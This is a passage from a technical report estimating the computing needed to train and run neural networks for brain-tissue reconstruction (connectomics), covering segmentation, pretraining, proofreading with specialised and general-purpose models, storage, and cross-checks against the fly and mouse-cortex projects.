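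A forward pass through the nnU-Net design takes about 210,000 FLOP per voxel, or 8.7 × 10¹⁰ per patch of this size. Training such a network on 2.3 × 10⁶ patches would take 3 × 8.7 × 10¹⁰ × 2.3 × 10⁶, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The number of labelled voxels, the patch size and the number of epochs come from the paper. The definition of an epoch and the compute per forward pass are assumptions, and the latter varies between the networks tested.

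nnU-Net's own default schedule gives nearly the same answer. It runs for 250,000 steps with two patches each, and if the patches are 128 voxels on a side, training takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100 at 50% utilisation would need less than half an hour for this, although networks this small often use a chip less efficiently.

### Spending beyond the final run

Researchers usually do many training runs for each network they publish. They have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and they do this largely by trial and error. Dong and colleagues tested a range of learning rates for every batch size and compared the results after 10,000 steps. They note that this kind of search greatly increases the computing needed. Sheridan and colleagues trained six kinds of affinity network for each of their three main datasets, and two of the six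 kinds each needed a pair of networks.

A reconstruction also needs more than one finished network. It may use FFNs for different resolutions, a network that marks blood vessels and cell bodies, and others for synapses. *Self-Supervised Learning of Synapse Types from EM Images* (2025) adds another, which sorts synapses by type after an FFN has segmented the tissue.

Segmentation networks often need more training before they work well on new tissue. *Robust neural circuit reconstruction from serial electron microscopy with convolutional recurrent networks* (2018) pointed out that leading networks were usually trained and tested on parts of the same volume, and that their weights needed fine-tuning on fresh labels before they worked well on another. *NeuroADDA* (2025) studied how to adapt U-Nets across six datasets from four organisms, and trained all its models on six RTX 2080 graphics cards.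 Even running at peak 32-bit speed for a full month, these cards would perform less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total.

No project seems to have published a complete account of its training runs, so any estimate of the total rests on assumptions. A laboratory that needed five networks, tried 20 settings for each, and went through the process three times as its labels improved would do 300 training runs. If each run took as much computing as training the Argonne FFN, the total would be 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 70 days on one H100. With U-Nets, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Both figures are probably too high, because most trial runs stop early.

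### Pretrained models

Self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn from unlabelled images. A common method hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A laboratory then fine-tunes the network on a small labelled set. Unlabelled images are plentiful, so pretraining removes the most obvious limit on how long training can usefully continue, which is the shortage of labelled images.

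It can still be cheap. Smerkous, Wang and Najafian (2026), in *AFFMAE*, pretrained a network with about 65 million weights on 187,270 electron-microscope images of kidney tissue, using one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. They went through the images 400 times. Their network is a transformer, which divides an image into small squares called tokens and needs about 6 FLOP per weight for each token during training. With 4,096 tokens per image, an ordinary transformer of this size would take:

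6 × 65 million × 4,096 × 187,270 × 400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The AFFMAE design needs about a quarter as many operations, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁹. The card would finish in about five days at a third of its peak speed.

TokenUnify is larger and segments neurons. Chen and colleagues pretrained it on over a terabyte of unlabelled images from flies, mice, rats and humans, using 32 A40 GPUs for 400 epochs. If every epoch covered the whole terabyte, at one byte per voxel, the network processed 4 × 10¹⁴ voxels. If the smallest version, with 28 million weights, needs as much computing per voxel in a forward pass as nnU-Net, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If computing rises in proportion to the number of weights, the largest version, with a billion, would need about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is probably too high, because the comparison between model sizes used only 100 epochs. The GPUs could have performed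 at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a month.

Other groups have assembled larger collections of microscope images, though most cover biology in general. *Unifying the Electron Microscopy Multiverse through a Large-scale Foundation Model* introduced EM-DINO, pretrained on 5 million electron-microscope images, and *EMCFsys* built its models on 4 million. Training an ordinary transformer the size of the AFFMAE network on 5 million images, with 400 passes through them, would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10²² for a network ten times as large.

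The most computing went into models that companies trained on everyday photographs and microscopists then adapted. *SAM4EM* (2025) adapts Segment Anything, Meta's general segmentation model, to electron-microscope images of brain tissue. Meta trained Segment Anything on 11 million images with over a billion outlined objects, using 256 A100 GPUs for 68 hours, or about 10²² FLOP at 50% utilisation. Cheng and colleagues start from DINOv3, a newer Meta model. Its largest version took about 61,000 H100-hours to train, or roughly 10²³ FLOP, and Meta trained the smaller versions to imitate it.

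Adapting such a model takes very little additional computing. *Are Vision Foundation Models foundational for electron microscopy image segmentation?* tested DINOv3 and two similar models on mitochondria, in one case leaving the model unchanged and training only a small extra network on its output. A laboratory that does this might use 10¹⁸ FLOP itself on a model that took Meta 10²³ FLOP to train, so its total depends on whether Meta's training counts.

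| Training run | Reported | Inferred | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net on mouse brain | Labelled voxels, patch size, epochs | Forward cost, meaning of an epoch | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| FFN at Argonne | Layers, patches, steps | Factor of 3 | 10¹⁹ |
| AFFMAE, kidney images | Images, epochs, weights | FLOP per weight and token | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| TokenUnify, largest version | Weights, data, GPUs | Length of training, forward cost | At most about 10²² |
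| Segment Anything | GPUs and hours | Utilisation | 10²² |
| DINOv3, largest version | GPU-hours | Utilisation | 10²³ |

### What it would take to reach 10²³ FLOP or more

Laws and proposals on AI training use figures such as 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Argonne run used a ten-thousandth of the lowest figure and a millionth of the highest. The U-Net used about one-seventeenth as much computing as the Argonne run.

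Repeating the same labels would be a poor use of so much computing. In the Argonne run, each labelled voxel had already passed through the network about 17,000 times on average, partly because the patches overlapped. Dong and colleagues saw little sign that the FFN was memorising its training block, but increasing the repetition another 10,000-fold would probably teach it little.

Scarce labels are therefore an obstacle today, but probably not a lasting one. Every proofread connectome is also a labelled dataset. The images behind FlyWire contain about 50 trillion voxels of neural tissue, over 300,000 times as many as Google's songbird labels. Synthetic data is another source of labels. *AxonSynth* (2026) trained a network to find axons in light-microscope images using only computer-generated examples, which did not have to look realistic as long as they were varied enough to cover the range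 of real images. Cheng and colleagues expect that large, openly available 3D volumes would let researchers pretrain general models directly on 3D neurons.

More data alone would not bring training to 10²³ FLOP. Ten training passes over the whole fly brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP with a network that uses as many operations per voxel as the Argonne FFN. With the same ten passes, reaching 10²³ FLOP would take about fifty times as many operations per voxel, or 7 × 10⁷, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 7 × 10⁹.

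Even if the network trained with 10²⁵ FLOP processed each voxel only once, segmenting a cubic millimetre would take 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times as much as the full FFN pipeline. Laboratories that want to map whole brains therefore have a strong reason to keep their networks small. They could instead train a large network and then train a small one to imitate it, as Meta did with DINOv3, but the large network would have to be accurate enough to justify the effort.

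The evidence so far that larger networks are more accurate is mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained networks without pretraining and tested them on one block of mouse brain, the best result came from a network with 1.5 million weights. The worst result with the same grouping algorithm came from one with 129 million. Pretraining helped the large network much more than the small one. With the group's own pretraining method, accuracy kept improving as networks grew to a billion weights, but with the usual method, which has the network fill in hidden parts of the image, it soon levelled off.

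A training run of 10²³ FLOP would take a hundred H100s a little over three weeks at 50% utilisation. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, and might try it to build a general model for tracing neurons in any species. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips almost eight months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them more than six years, and is very unlikely for a network that only segments neurons.

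## Alignment, synapse detection and automated proofreading

Aligning sections, finding synapses and classifying cells can together take one to two times as many FLOP as affinity-based segmentation, though they add only a few percent to a full FFN pipeline. Part of this work runs on CPUs, where the number of FLOP is a poor guide to cost. The computing needed for automated proofreading is harder to predict, because a small network built for the task would use very little, but a large general-purpose AI model could use hundreds of times as much as affinity-based segmentation.

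### Aligning and masking the images

The networks that align neighbouring sections output deformation fields, which record how far each pixel has to move. Other software smooths these fields so that small errors don't build up over thousands of sections, then moves each image's pixels to their new positions. The networks run on GPUs, and the computing they need grows in proportion to the volume because they compare each section with only a few neighbours.

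Alignment needs fewer operations than segmentation because it works on 2D images. A 3 × 3 convolution with 32 channels in and out takes 9 × 32 × 32 × 2 = 18,432 FLOP per pixel, a third as many as the 3D version, and twenty such layers take about 370,000. If the images are first shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, this falls to about 23,000 FLOP per original pixel, less than 1% of the 3 million per voxel for affinity-based segmentation. The number of layers and the resolution are assumptions, but even at full resolution the twenty-layer network would add only about 12% to the computation for segmentation.

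Laboratories also use networks to mark folds, cracks and other damage, so that the segmentation software doesn't trace neurons through them. These features are large enough to find at low resolution. Schubert, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) used a similar approach in *SyConn2*, their open-source toolkit for analysing connectomes. They mapped myelin, the fatty sheath around some axons, with a U-Net at a quarter of full resolution along each axis, which leaves 1/64 of the voxels. Overlap between blocks raised the number of voxels processed by about half. If the network used a million FLOP for each voxel it processed, it would add only 24,000 FLOP per full-resolution voxel.

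### Finding synapses and classifying cells

Synapses are much smaller, so they have to be detected at or near full resolution. Schubert and colleagues started from maps in which a 3D network had marked synaptic junctions, mitochondria and clouds of vesicles (the packets of transmitter on the sending side of a synapse). A network like nnU-Net, with generous overlap between blocks, would need about 1.7 million FLOP per voxel to mark these structures, just over half as much as affinity-based segmentation.

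Assigning a synapse to its two neurons mostly involves comparing labels, which SyConn2 does on CPUs. For each voxel on the surface of a cell, it records which other cell lies opposite. It treats any overlap between such a contact and a predicted junction as a possible synapse, and joins fragments up to 250 nm apart if they connect the same two cells. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that each possible synapse is real, using ten features such as its size and the vesicles nearby. Schubert and colleagues trained this classifier on only 300 examples.

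To classify cells, SyConn2 represents their surfaces as scattered points, which takes far less data than voxels. Some of its networks distinguish parts of a cell, such as axons, dendrites and the small spines on dendrites. Another identifies the type of neuron from 20 samples of its surface, each with 50,000 points. These networks run on GPUs, and the amount of computing they need depends on the total surface area of the neurons, which also grows roughly in proportion to the volume of tissue.

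### The cost of running SyConn2

Schubert and colleagues timed their software on 1.812 trillion voxels of songbird brain, each measuring 10 × 10 × 25 nm. They rented 24 machines from Google, each with 32 virtual CPU cores and two P100 GPUs. For the steps that needed no GPU, they assumed the lower price of machines without one.

| Part of the job | Hours | Hourly price | Cost per teravoxel |
|---|---|---|---|
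| Storing data and extracting synapses, on CPUs | 68.56 | $1.325 per machine | $1,200 |
| Classifying cells, on GPUs and CPUs | 8.44 | $3.36 per machine | $380 |
| Disk and four file servers | 77 | $6.23 in all | $260 |
| Total | | | $1,840 |

The first cost, for example, is 24 machines × 68.56 hours × $1.325 / 1.812 teravoxels. A cubic millimetre contains 400 teravoxels at this resolution, so it would cost about $740,000. These prices do not include segmenting the neurons or predicting where the synaptic junctions, vesicles and mitochondria are, because the software took those maps as inputs.

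At peak speed, the 48 GPUs could have performed 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 8.44 hours, or 8 million FLOP per voxel. At a third of peak speed, classifying the cells would have taken about 3 million FLOP per voxel, the same as affinity-based segmentation. An older version of the software, which classified cells from rendered pictures of them, took 27.51 hours for the same job.

The CPU work accounts for about two thirds of the cost. On the same rented GPUs, again at a third of peak speed, affinity-based segmentation would cost about $420 per teravoxel and the full FFN pipeline about $42,000. A laboratory that uses affinities could therefore spend over four times as much on the steps in the table as on segmentation. Newer hardware probably increases this ratio, because GPUs have improved much faster than CPUs.

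### Storage and data movement

Chips can segment images only as fast as storage delivers them. An H100 at 50% utilisation performs 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough to segment 170 million voxels per second using affinities. If each voxel takes one byte, that means reading 170 megabytes per second. Writing three affinities per voxel, at one byte each, adds another 500 megabytes per second. A hundred H100s would need to read 17 gigabytes and write 50 gigabytes every second.

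A network connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a petabyte of images would take more than nine days to arrive, while the hundred chips could segment it in 17 hours. With the full FFN pipeline, the same chips would read only 170 megabytes per second, which is easy to supply. The less computing a segmentation method needs, the more likely storage is to limit the speed.

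A laboratory can reduce the traffic by keeping its chips close to its disks, running several networks on each block while it is in memory, and discarding intermediate results such as affinities. But fast storage is expensive. At the price Schubert and colleagues paid for disk space, keeping the 400 terabytes of images from a cubic millimetre online for a year would cost about $1.7 million, more than twice as much as running SyConn2 on them. Slower storage costs less but makes the images harder to reprocess.

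Payne (2024), of the nonprofit E11 Bio, estimates in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that storing a mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Payne therefore expects laboratories to process images as they arrive and keep a compressed version. The computing would then have to keep up with the microscopes, and a laboratory that had deleted its raw images could not segment them again with a better network. A project short of chips could spread the computing over a longer period only by slowing down its microscopes or paying for more storage.

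### How long proofreading takes people

*ConnectomeBench* cites an estimate of 33 person-years for proofreading the fly brain. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 28 minutes for each of the 140,000 neurons, within Schons's range of 20 to 30 minutes. The roughly three million edits average 21 per neuron and about 80 seconds each.

Mouse neurons take far longer, at 40 hours or more each. Dividing the million or so edits to the mouse cortex by the 1,433 neurons with proofread axons gives roughly 700 edits per neuron. This is probably too high, because some of those edits were to the other 80,000 or so neurons in the volume. At 700 edits in 40 hours, each edit takes about three and a half minutes, including the time spent looking for errors.

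Computing can replace some of this labour because most edits depend on a small visual judgement, such as whether two segments belong to the same neuron, and laboratories have recorded millions of these judgements. On the male fly, the model that Huang and colleagues trained let proofreaders make 90% of the merges with 20% of the effort. It also automatically made merges that would have taken people about four years. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time from a tracing method that needs no further training. Even so, Januszewski and Jain write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that mapping a fly brain still takes years of human checking and annotation.

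### PATHFINDER

PATHFINDER, the Google system that assembles FFN fragments into neurons, checks each proposed combination with a classifier called SHAPE. The classifier uses 8,192 points from the surface of a fragment, all within 10 micrometres of a chosen centre. Google trained it on human-proofread axons and on false examples made by merging unrelated pieces. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) also uses surface points, because image-based networks capture too little of a neuron's overall shape.

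In a test on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER's error rate for axons was about a tenth that of earlier systems. Its developers estimated that this could speed up proofreading of a whole mouse brain by as much as 84 times. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor to reduce an earlier estimate of 300,000 person-years to about 3,600.

That may be optimistic. PATHFINDER still left 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon, and a cubic millimetre of cortex contains several kilometres of axon. If it contains four, about three million errors would remain. At 80 seconds each, fixing them would take 35 person-years, or about 17,500 for 500 such volumes. The lower figure could still be right if most of the remaining errors are quick to fix or too minor to matter.

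Rieger and colleagues then reduced the errors by another 4.4%, which they estimate would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. They trained a network called MoGen to generate artificial pieces of neurons, which replaced 10% of SHAPE's examples of false merges. Using more artificial examples gave worse results. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) attributes most of the gain to fewer merge errors. MoGen trained for about three weeks on 16 A100 GPUs, which could have performed at most 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. The real figure is probably far lower, since the network has only 10.7 million weights, but proofreading tools can take as much training as segmentation networks.

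### Protein barcodes

*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM, which makes neurons easier to tell apart before software processes the images. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with viruses that carry genes for 18 different proteins. Each infected neuron makes a random subset of these proteins, which spread throughout the cell. The researchers then image the tissue by expansion microscopy, staining it for a few proteins at a time. The 18 proteins allow 262,143 combinations, which serve as barcodes. In a pilot study of mouse hippocampus, 80% of cells had a unique barcode.

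Payne and colleagues traced neurons about four times as far before meeting an error by adding barcodes to affinity-based segmentation. Their software then calculated the average barcode of each segment and joined nearby segments that matched, even across gaps in the tissue. Together, the two steps increased the distance eightfold. Comparing two barcodes of 18 numbers takes about 50 FLOP, so this kind of proofreading needs almost no computing.

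The images also have larger voxels, of 35 × 35 × 80 nm, so a cubic millimetre contains only 10¹³ of them, a hundredth as many as at 10 nm, although the microscope records 23 values for each. But the eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the viruses, and the software can wrongly join neighbours whose barcodes happen to match. Payne and colleagues hope to combine the barcodes with more detailed images of all the surrounding tissue, which would again require much of the segmentation work.

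### General-purpose models as proofreaders

*ConnectomeBench* tested whether AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude could proofread without special training. The models saw pictures of traced shapes from the top, side and front. OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly between two candidates for the missing piece of a neuron 82.8% of the time for the fly and 79.0% for the mouse. The models generally did badly at detecting merges. The researchers asked most questions five to ten times and took the most common answer, which takes five to ten times the computing of asking once.

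*ConnectomeBench2* (2026) provides 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, covering mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. A specialised vision transformer trained on these reached human-level accuracy on both splits and merges.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* used the same data to test newer general-purpose models. Given no examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 73%, where guessing would score 50%. Four examples raised the best score to 76%. The researchers also fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 12 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. These models scored about 94% on splits and 90% on merges, about the same as a specialised network working from the same microscope images.

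The general-purpose models did better at finding merges in species absent from their fine-tuning data. On human tissue, Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 77.3%, compared with 66.9% for the best specialised network. On zebrafish, the scores were 82.7% and 74.7%.

None of these scores is high enough for a model to work alone. If proofreading a mouse neuron takes 7,000 checks, a model that is right 94% of the time makes 420 mistakes. Many real cases may be easier than those in the benchmark, but a laboratory would probably still accept the software's decisions only when its confidence score was high, and send the rest to people or a stronger model.

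### FLOP per correction

The specialised network in this comparison is a ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with about 86 million weights. It looks at four images of 224 × 224 pixels for a possible split. If it divides each into 196 tokens and uses 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one check takes:

2 × 86 million × 196 × 4 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP

A general-purpose model with 12 billion weights needs 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to process about 1,000 tokens of images and text. Developers do not publish the sizes of the largest models. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to process 10,000 tokens of images and reasoning.

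Each correction requires several checks, because the software also has to reject wrong candidates and inspect places that turn out to have no error. At 700 corrections per mouse neuron and an assumed ten checks per correction, each neuron needs 7,000 checks. The table applies this figure to the roughly 84,000 neurons in the MICrONS volume, treated as one cubic millimetre.

| Method | FLOP per check | FLOP per neuron | H100-days per mm³ |
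|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| General-purpose model, 12 billion weights | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 330 |
| Large general-purpose model | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 27,000 |
| The same, asked ten times | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 270,000 |
| *Affinity-based segmentation, for comparison* | | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 70 |
| *Full FFN pipeline, for comparison* | | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7,000 |

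Proofreading takes more computing than affinity-based segmentation if each check needs more than about 5 × 10¹² FLOP, and more than the full FFN pipeline if each check needs more than 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A check by the 12-billion-weight model exceeds the first threshold, and a check by the large model exceeds both.

Using the large model could still be much cheaper than human labour. An H100 at 50% utilisation performs the 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP needed for one check in four seconds, which costs about a third of a cent at $3 an hour. Ten checks would cost about 3 cents, while a person paid $25 an hour costs about $1.40 per correction. If the large model were accurate enough, a laboratory would have good reason to use it, even though it takes about four times as much computing as the FFN pipeline.

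Better segmentation would reduce the number of checks. The three million axon errors left by PATHFINDER come to fewer than 40 per neuron, although dendrites would add some. Checking these with the large model would take about a fifth as much computing as the FFN pipeline. If a specialised network passed on only the hardest 5% of checks, the large model would need about 1% as much computing as the pipeline.

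### Dependence on general-purpose models

Limits on AI training are aimed at large general-purpose models, so they can affect a project that uses one even if the project does little training itself. Fine-tuning a 12-billion-weight model on the roughly 530,000 training examples in *ConnectomeBench2* would take at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass, similar to training a few segmentation networks. Training the original model takes far more. At 6 FLOP per weight for each token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 12 billion weights and 9 × 10²⁴ for one that uses 100 billion.

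If training of new models stopped, a laboratory that had downloaded an open model could keep running it, as long as the rules allowed its use. It would lose access to a model on a company's servers if the company withdrew it. For species with many recorded corrections, specialised networks are about as accurate as general-purpose models and much cheaper to run. In a new species, giving up general-purpose models could mean more missed merges until people had made enough corrections to train a replacement.

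## Checking the method against the fly and mouse-cortex reconstructions

Reconstructing a petabyte of brain images takes roughly 10²¹ FLOP with affinity-based segmentation and up to about 10²³ FLOP with flood-filling networks (FFNs). We calculated these totals by applying estimates of compute per voxel to finished projects, correcting for the resolution at which the networks ran and how often they ran. Measured processing speeds agree with the affinity figure to within a factor of about two. The FFN figure is harder to test because Google reported using thousands of chips on the fly brain but not for how long, so its report would also be consistent with a total hundreds of times higher.

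### Dividing the images among machines

*Igneous*, a paper on software for processing finished segmentations, points out that volumes of this size are far too large for a single computer. Laboratories therefore cut the images into blocks called chunks. A neural network's output at any voxel depends only on the image within its field of view, so a machine can process a chunk using only the images of that chunk and a margin of surrounding tissue.

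*Chunkflow* (Wu, Silversmith and colleagues, 2019) describes the software that a group at Princeton University built for this. A network can need a thousand times as much memory as the image it processes, so the software divides each chunk into small overlapping patches. It runs the network on every patch and averages the results where patches overlap, giving more weight to voxels near the centre of a patch, where the predictions are more reliable. It then cuts off the chunk's margin and saves the rest.

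The overlaps require some extra computing, but the machines never have to exchange results. In the Argonne training run, by contrast, every machine had to share its weight changes after each step. Chips that only run a trained network don't need fast connections to one another or to be in the same building. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by using a workstation in their laboratory together with machines rented from Google and Amazon.

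An online queue holds one task for each chunk, and any free machine can take one. The queue hides that task from the other machines for a fixed time. The machine deletes the task when it finishes. If it crashes or loses its connection, the task becomes visible again after that time and another machine picks it up.

This makes it safe to use interruptible machines, which cloud companies rent out cheaply when they would otherwise be idle and can take back at any time. If a machine is taken back, the laboratory loses only the chunk it was working on. In 2019, Google charged $0.135 an hour for an interruptible K80 GPU and $0.45 for one it would not take back.

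Google runs its FFN separately on small blocks and joins the results where they overlap, although an FFN could in principle follow a neuron from one end of the brain to the other. According to *Large-scale image segmentation based on distributed clustering algorithms* (Lu, Zlateski and Seung, 2021), Google joined the blocks cautiously for part of the fly brain, which prevented many merge errors but cut some neurons at the edges of blocks.

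Agglomeration after affinity-based segmentation is much harder to divide into chunks. The software scores each pair of touching fragments by the average affinity across their whole contact surface, which may continue into the next chunk. The order of joins also matters, because the software always joins the highest-scoring pair and every join changes the scores of the fragments around it. A small difference in one place can therefore affect the result far away.

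Lu and colleagues solved this by postponing some decisions. Within a chunk, the software freezes every fragment that touches the edge, because part of its surface may be missing. It also freezes any fragment whose best match is already frozen. Two of the remaining fragments can join whenever each is the other's best match. The software then combines eight chunks into one that is twice as long in each direction and repeats the process with the fragments left over, until a single chunk covers the whole volume.

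The result is exactly what one enormous computer would have produced, provided that the scores satisfy a condition. If A(I, K) is the score between fragments I and K, then joining I to another fragment J must never produce a higher score with K than the better of the two had before:

A(I ∪ J, K) ≤ max(A(I, K), A(J, K))

An average over the contact surface meets this requirement, because the average for a combined surface lies between the averages for its parts. Two fragments that are each other's best match therefore remain so when other fragments are joined, and the software can join them early.

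The group tested the method on a pilot block of mouse cortex measuring 250 × 140 × 90 micrometres. *Reconstruction of neocortex* (Turner, Macrina and colleagues, 2022) describes the block. Grouping its 133 million fragments took three days and 300 gigabytes of memory when the software processed the block as a whole. Dividing the block among up to 100 machines cut the time to two hours.

### A measured speed for affinity networks

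Wu and colleagues timed an affinity-predicting U-Net on four kinds of hardware. Dividing each machine's peak rate by its measured speed gives an upper bound on the FLOP the network used per voxel. The machines and speeds in the table come from their paper, while the peak rates are approximate and assume 32-bit arithmetic.

| Hardware | Voxels per second | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP per voxel, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
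| Nvidia T4 GPU | 880,000 | 8.1 × 10¹² | 9 × 10⁶ |
| Nvidia K80 GPU | 679,000 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁶ |
| Nvidia GTX 970 GPU | 471,000 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁶ |
| Google machine with four virtual CPU cores | 105,000 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁶ |

The CPU gives the tightest limit because programs can use a larger share of its peak rate. A single U-Net with generous overlap should need about 1.7 million FLOP per voxel, judging by the published operation count for nnU-Net. If this network needed the same, the CPU ran at about 70% of its peak, as in Matveev and colleagues' carefully optimised pipeline, and the GPUs ran at roughly 20 to 25% of theirs, all of which are ordinary values.

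The central estimate of 3 million FLOP per voxel for affinity-based segmentation therefore looks slightly high for one network and about right for two. An estimate of 10,000 or 100 million FLOP per voxel would not fit the measurements.

The test volume was a block of mouse cortex with 71 billion voxels of 12 × 12 × 29 nm. A single T4 could have processed it in 22 hours for about $8, at the measured price of $0.11 per billion voxels.

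### The fly brain, segmented twice

FAFB, short for "full adult fly brain", is a set of electron-microscope images with voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nm. Two groups have segmented all of it, Google with FFNs and the Princeton group with affinities.

*Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's version. The images fill a box of 995 × 537 × 283 micrometres, but only about 40 trillion of its voxels, or 0.026 mm³, are tissue. Google first ran the FFN five times at a resolution of 16 × 16 × 40 nm, using different starting conditions, and combined the runs by consensus. Each complete run covered two trillion voxels.

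Some fine branches were too thin to follow at that resolution. A second FFN, working at 8 × 8 × 40 nm, filled in the places that were still empty. These made up 1.5 trillion of the eight trillion voxels at that resolution. The calculation uses the 1.05 million FLOP per voxel for one pass of the network and the 59 visits to each voxel:

voxels processed: 5 × 2 trillion + 1.5 trillion = 11.5 trillion

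segmentation: 11.5 × 10¹² × 1.05 × 10⁶ × 59 ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

with agglomeration: 7 × 10²⁰ × 2.16 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The factor of 2.16 for agglomeration comes from the songbird project and may not fit the fly well. In the fly, the FFN tested possible joins in blocks of 60 × 60 × 30 voxels at three resolutions. The number of tests, and therefore the amount of computing, depends on how many fragments touch.

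Multiplying all 40 trillion tissue voxels by the full pipeline's 3.2 × 10⁸ FLOP would give 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than eight times as much. Li and colleagues report that working from coarse to fine cut the computation by an order of magnitude. The voxel counts support this, since five runs at the microscope's resolution would have processed 200 trillion voxels, about 17 times as many as the actual schedule did.

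Li and colleagues revised their paper in October 2020, adding a segmentation step at the full resolution of 4 × 4 × 40 nm. The total rises to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP if this step covered about a fifth of the tissue, as the step at 8 nm did, and to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP if it covered all of the tissue.

The hardware provides only a loose check. *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain* (Li and Maitin-Shepard, 2019) reports that Google used "thousands of Cloud TPUs", but gives neither the version nor the running time. One version available then was a board of four chips with a combined peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 10% utilisation, 2,000 of these boards would perform 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 hours.

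Utilisation that low is plausible because these TPUs multiply numbers on a grid 128 units wide, and an FFN layer with 32 output channels would probably fill no more than a quarter of it. Still, "thousands of Cloud TPUs" could mean very different amounts of computing. A month at peak speed on the same 2,000 boards would be 9 × 10²³ FLOP, 600 times the prediction.

The Princeton group's segmentation of the same images became the basis of FlyWire. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that hosts talks on new technologies, says that Thomas Macrina managed the computing team for both this segmentation and the mouse cortex project. At 8 × 8 × 40 nm, the resolution used for the mouse, the fly's tissue has 10 trillion voxels. Affinity-based segmentation would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the compute predicted for FFN. It would take 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 16 nm and 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 4 nm.

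These predictions don't test the method, but they suggest that the job was small. At the speed and price that Wu and colleagues measured, running one affinity network over the brain at 8 nm would take a single T4 GPU about 130 days, or 100 of them a little over a day, and cost about $1,100. Counts of the tissue range from 40 to 50 trillion voxels, which would change any of these figures by at most a quarter.

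### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The MICrONS reconstruction of mouse visual cortex allows a more complete calculation because Bae and colleagues list the networks and the resolution at which each one ran. In the living animal, the block measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm, or 0.93 mm³. Segmentation used voxels of 8 × 8 × 40 nm, or 2,560 nm³, so the block contains about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ voxels.

The size of the raw image data is consistent with this count. At the original 4 nm, the block would have four times as many voxels, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which is 1.4 petabytes at one byte per voxel. The raw images total 2 petabytes, but the reconstruction used only about 20,000 of the 26,652 imaged sections, because the team rejected a region where it had lost several in a row. The sections it used are three quarters of the total, or about 1.5 petabytes.

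Lu and colleagues worked on a box of 1.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 mm, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ voxels. The box appears to cover the larger of the two pieces the team divided the block into, which has 65% of the sections. Dividing by 0.65 gives 4.5 × 10¹⁴ voxels for the whole block. This is a quarter more than the first count, probably because the box includes empty space around the tissue.

Three networks ran over the whole volume at 8 × 8 × 40 nm. One predicted affinities. Another labelled each voxel as axon, dendrite, cell body, blood vessel or glia (the brain's supporting cells), and these labels later stopped the software from joining an axon to a dendrite. The third found synapses. With 3 million FLOP per voxel for affinities and 1.7 million for each of the others, the calculation is:

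affinities: 3.6 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

all three networks: 3.6 × 10¹⁴ × 6.4 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

*Petascale neural circuit reconstruction*, the 2021 paper on the software, also lists networks for aligning the images and for assigning each synapse to its two neurons. Neither task adds much computing. Popovych, Macrina and colleagues (2024) describe the method for the last stage of alignment in *Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy*. That stage used pixels 64 nm across, and there are only 1/64 as many of these as 8 nm pixels. The networks that found cell nuclei, folds and cracks ran at the same resolution.

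The network that assigned synapses ran once for each of the 524 million synapses. If it processed 100,000 voxels each time and used 210,000 FLOP per voxel, as nnU-Net does, it needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the total.

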